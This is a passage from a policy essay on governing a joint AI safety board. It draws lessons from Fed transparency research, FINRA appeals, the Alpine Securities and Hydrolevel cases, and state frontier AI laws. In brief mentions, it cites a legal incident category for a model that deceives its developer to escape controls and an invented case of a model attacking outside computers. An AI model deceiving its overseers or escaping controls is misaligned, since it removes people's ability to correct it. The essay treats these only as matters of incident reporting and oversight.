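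A comparison of the years before and after 1993 can also confuse the effect of publication with changes in the economy. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addresses this by comparing newer members with experienced ones across 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. In an invented example, newcomers' interjections fall from ten to six per meeting and veterans' from ten to eight. The shared fall of two might come from a calmer economy, so the method attributes only the newcomers' extra fall of two to publication. It therefore misses any effect publication had on both groups equally.

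To measure what members talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a statistical model that groups words that tend to appear together into topics, then estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their view of the economy, which they have usually prepared for weeks. Newcomers began to use more numbers and cover more topics in this part, which suggests that the prospect of publication made them prepare better (the discipline effect).

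In the second part, where members respond to the chairman's proposal with less preparation, newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. This conformity effect is consistent with the earlier finding on spoken dissent. Meetings as a whole became more scripted and less interactive.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how often colleagues took up the topics a member had raised, giving more weight to influence over members who were themselves influential. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. The evidence is indirect, because a member can change what a committee discusses without improving its decisions. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that publication only reduces dissent.

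### Publishing votes on security findings

An AI board's meetings have two parts, much like the Fed's. Firms prepare written test findings in advance, and then their representatives argue about what to do. Publishing each firm's findings and the reasons for its vote should encourage careful preparation. Keeping the argument private should make it easier for a representative to admit a doubt or change sides.

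The comparison is weaker when it comes to whom the voters want to impress. Fed members care about their standing as economists, but a developer's representative also has an employer, who may get a full account of the meeting the same day. Keeping the discussion private would protect the representative from journalists but not from their chief executive. The pressure to conform might also come from the firm that supplies everyone's computing power rather than from the chair.

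Full transcripts could also push the real discussion into private conversations. Former Fed governor Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan would visit the other governors' offices in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at regional bank presidents, who work away from Washington and had fewer such conversations. If rival developers settled votes in private calls, both competition lawyers and the public would be concerned.

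Delayed publication suits security findings because a description of a flaw is most useful to attackers before the developer fixes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. A safety body could publish the outcome and vote count on the day of the vote, and the named votes and reasons after 90 days. Without a fixed date, a developer could keep an embarrassing record closed by never finishing the repair. The Fed's five-year delay would be too long, since by then the model would be obsolete and most of the representatives would have changed jobs. An independent reviewer could hold back specific details beyond the 90 days.

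### Appeals that take longer than the halt

A developer that loses a vote will want somebody outside the board to review the decision. At FINRA, a firm can appeal from a hearing panel to a national council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Outsiders can also challenge rules that the SEC has approved. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the SEC could not give a "boilerplate" refusal to a broker's request to strike down FINRA's arbitration rules, according to Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026).

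Appeals to the SEC can be very slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, an advocacy group that opposes much of the power of US regulators, describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker (NCLA, 2026). His case took FINRA four years, the SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal took two more. The group also says the SEC spent ten years on a firm's appeal against penalties from the New York Stock Exchange. In October, appeals court judges heard a complaint about that delay and seemed unmoved by it, according to *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026).

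An appeal that takes that long is useless against a thirty-day halt. An AI body could give an independent panel ten days to rule and keep the halt in force until then. The panel should be able to order new tests, since a panel that sees only the board's file depends on the people whose decision it is reviewing. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, calls the SEC's review of FINRA "symbolic at best" for this reason, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

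### Alpine Securities and the limits on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law, the government may not give authority to a private organisation unless an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or change what the organisation does, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. If the organisation is really part of the government, the problem is instead whether its officers were appointed as the Constitution requires.

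Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has used both arguments against FINRA. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine sued in October 2022. In April 2023 FINRA started an expedited proceeding to expel the firm, after concluding that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports these details.

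In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm must close its securities business at once, and a later review can't undo the damage, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It did not decide whether FINRA's officers need a government appointment. One judge would have gone further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations or prosecutions and that FINRA therefore acts alone until the SEC accepts an appeal, according to Carlton Fields, a law firm.

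The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. On 23 April 2026, trial judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims. She held that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC control, and that Alpine must take its demand for a jury trial directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine's lawyer said it would appeal, and in October a different broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through its own hearings (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026), so the limits are still uncertain.

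A voluntary AI body would mostly avoid these limits, because it would exercise no government power. The limits would matter if Congress required developers to get the body's approval before releasing a model. Courts might then treat a halt more like an expulsion than a fine, since a successful appeal can't give a developer back the thirty days. If they did, an agency would have to review each halt before it began. The safest design would probably let the private body recommend an emergency halt and have a government official on call to order it.

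### The letter that nobody voted on

Even careful voting rules don't protect a body from members who act in its name without a vote. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society, a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer.

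John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped to write a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. The society's staff routinely passed such letters to Hardin, who wrote the reply to the letter he had helped to write. He called the reply "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. A full-time employee of the society signed it on the society's stationery without checking it. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff repeated this to customers.

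Hydrolevel complained the following year. The subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm part of the reply, and the society then wrote that the code did not forbid time delays but added a warning James had suggested. After a newspaper article in 1974, the society investigated, failed to discover James's role and praised him for his forthright conduct. His part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time its lawsuit came to trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its other assets.

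The society argued that it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the two men had appeared to speak with its authority. The court reasoned that if a body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

An AI body would run the same risk if one developer's employee could issue an interpretation of a testing standard that made a rival's model look unsafe. Recusal would have kept James out only if someone had known he helped write the inquiry. The body should therefore record who drafted each inquiry and reply, have two people from different firms approve every interpretation, and let an affected developer respond before the body issues it. It also needs insurance, because a body with annual revenue of about $3 million, like the Frontier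 Model Forum, couldn't pay a large judgment by itself.

People outside the industry can sometimes sue a standards body too. In 1996 the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had advised against extra screening of donated blood in the early years of AIDS. A patient who caught HIV from a transfusion had sued, and the jury put 30% of the blame on the association. Other courts have been more reluctant to hold associations responsible for their standards.

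### What a developer can't hand over

A joint vote doesn't relieve a developer of its duties under state law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. In September 2026, the laws' main sponsors asked developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify, but wrote that they did not see such a framework as a replacement for government action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

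California's law, in force since January 2026, places its duties on the company that trains the model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve physical harm, but one category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In the invented case of the seven developers, the developer that trained the model would have to decide for itself whether the attack on outside computers qualified, and its deadline would stay the same even if the board voted to blame a badly configured test.

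New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting. A developer that waited for a board to vote on the sixth day, as in the earlier emergency rule, could miss that deadline and face a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A shared body's rules should therefore state that members report to governments on their own schedule. The rules also can't use confidentiality to silence everyone, because California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and it forbids developers to sign contracts that would prevent such warnings.

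The California law could make some joint votes enforceable. If a large developer's published framework promised to obey the shared body, ignoring a vote could break state law and bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with a halt that costs $10 million a day. The developer could also amend its framework to drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

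Victims can also sue a developer that followed every joint standard. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A test that all the leading developers had approved would help a developer's defence but would not guarantee its success.

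### Whether the public should have a say

All these forms of review leave most people out of the original decision. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes choices in private meetings with no political accountability. It cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Sam Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

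The usual reply is that the public can't judge evidence it isn't allowed to see. An open hearing on how a model escapes its safeguards would teach attackers how to defeat them, and few people could interpret the test results. Polls are also a poor guide to a particular case. Someone who wants a general pause may have no view on whether one failed test in 1,000 justifies holding back a model that a hospital already uses.

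This reply is convincing about test results but much less so about how much risk to accept. In the earlier example, the right threshold depended on whether an unsafe release was 14 or 130 times as bad as a needless halt. Firms and engineers have no special expertise on that question, and answering it requires no secret information. A legislature could set the ratio, or a body could ask a randomly chosen group of citizens to hear evidence and recommend one. Ireland used such an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. A few elected representatives with security clearance could examine the secret evidence on the public's behalf, as legislators already do with intelligence agencies.

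Private deliberation can also come before public approval. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret, and James Madison believed publicity would have made them less willing to speak freely, as Meade and Stasavage recall. But their draft had no force until elected state conventions debated and ratified it. Developers could likewise draft a shared body's charter and risk limits in private and then submit them to Congress, while only people who had seen the evidence voted on individual models.
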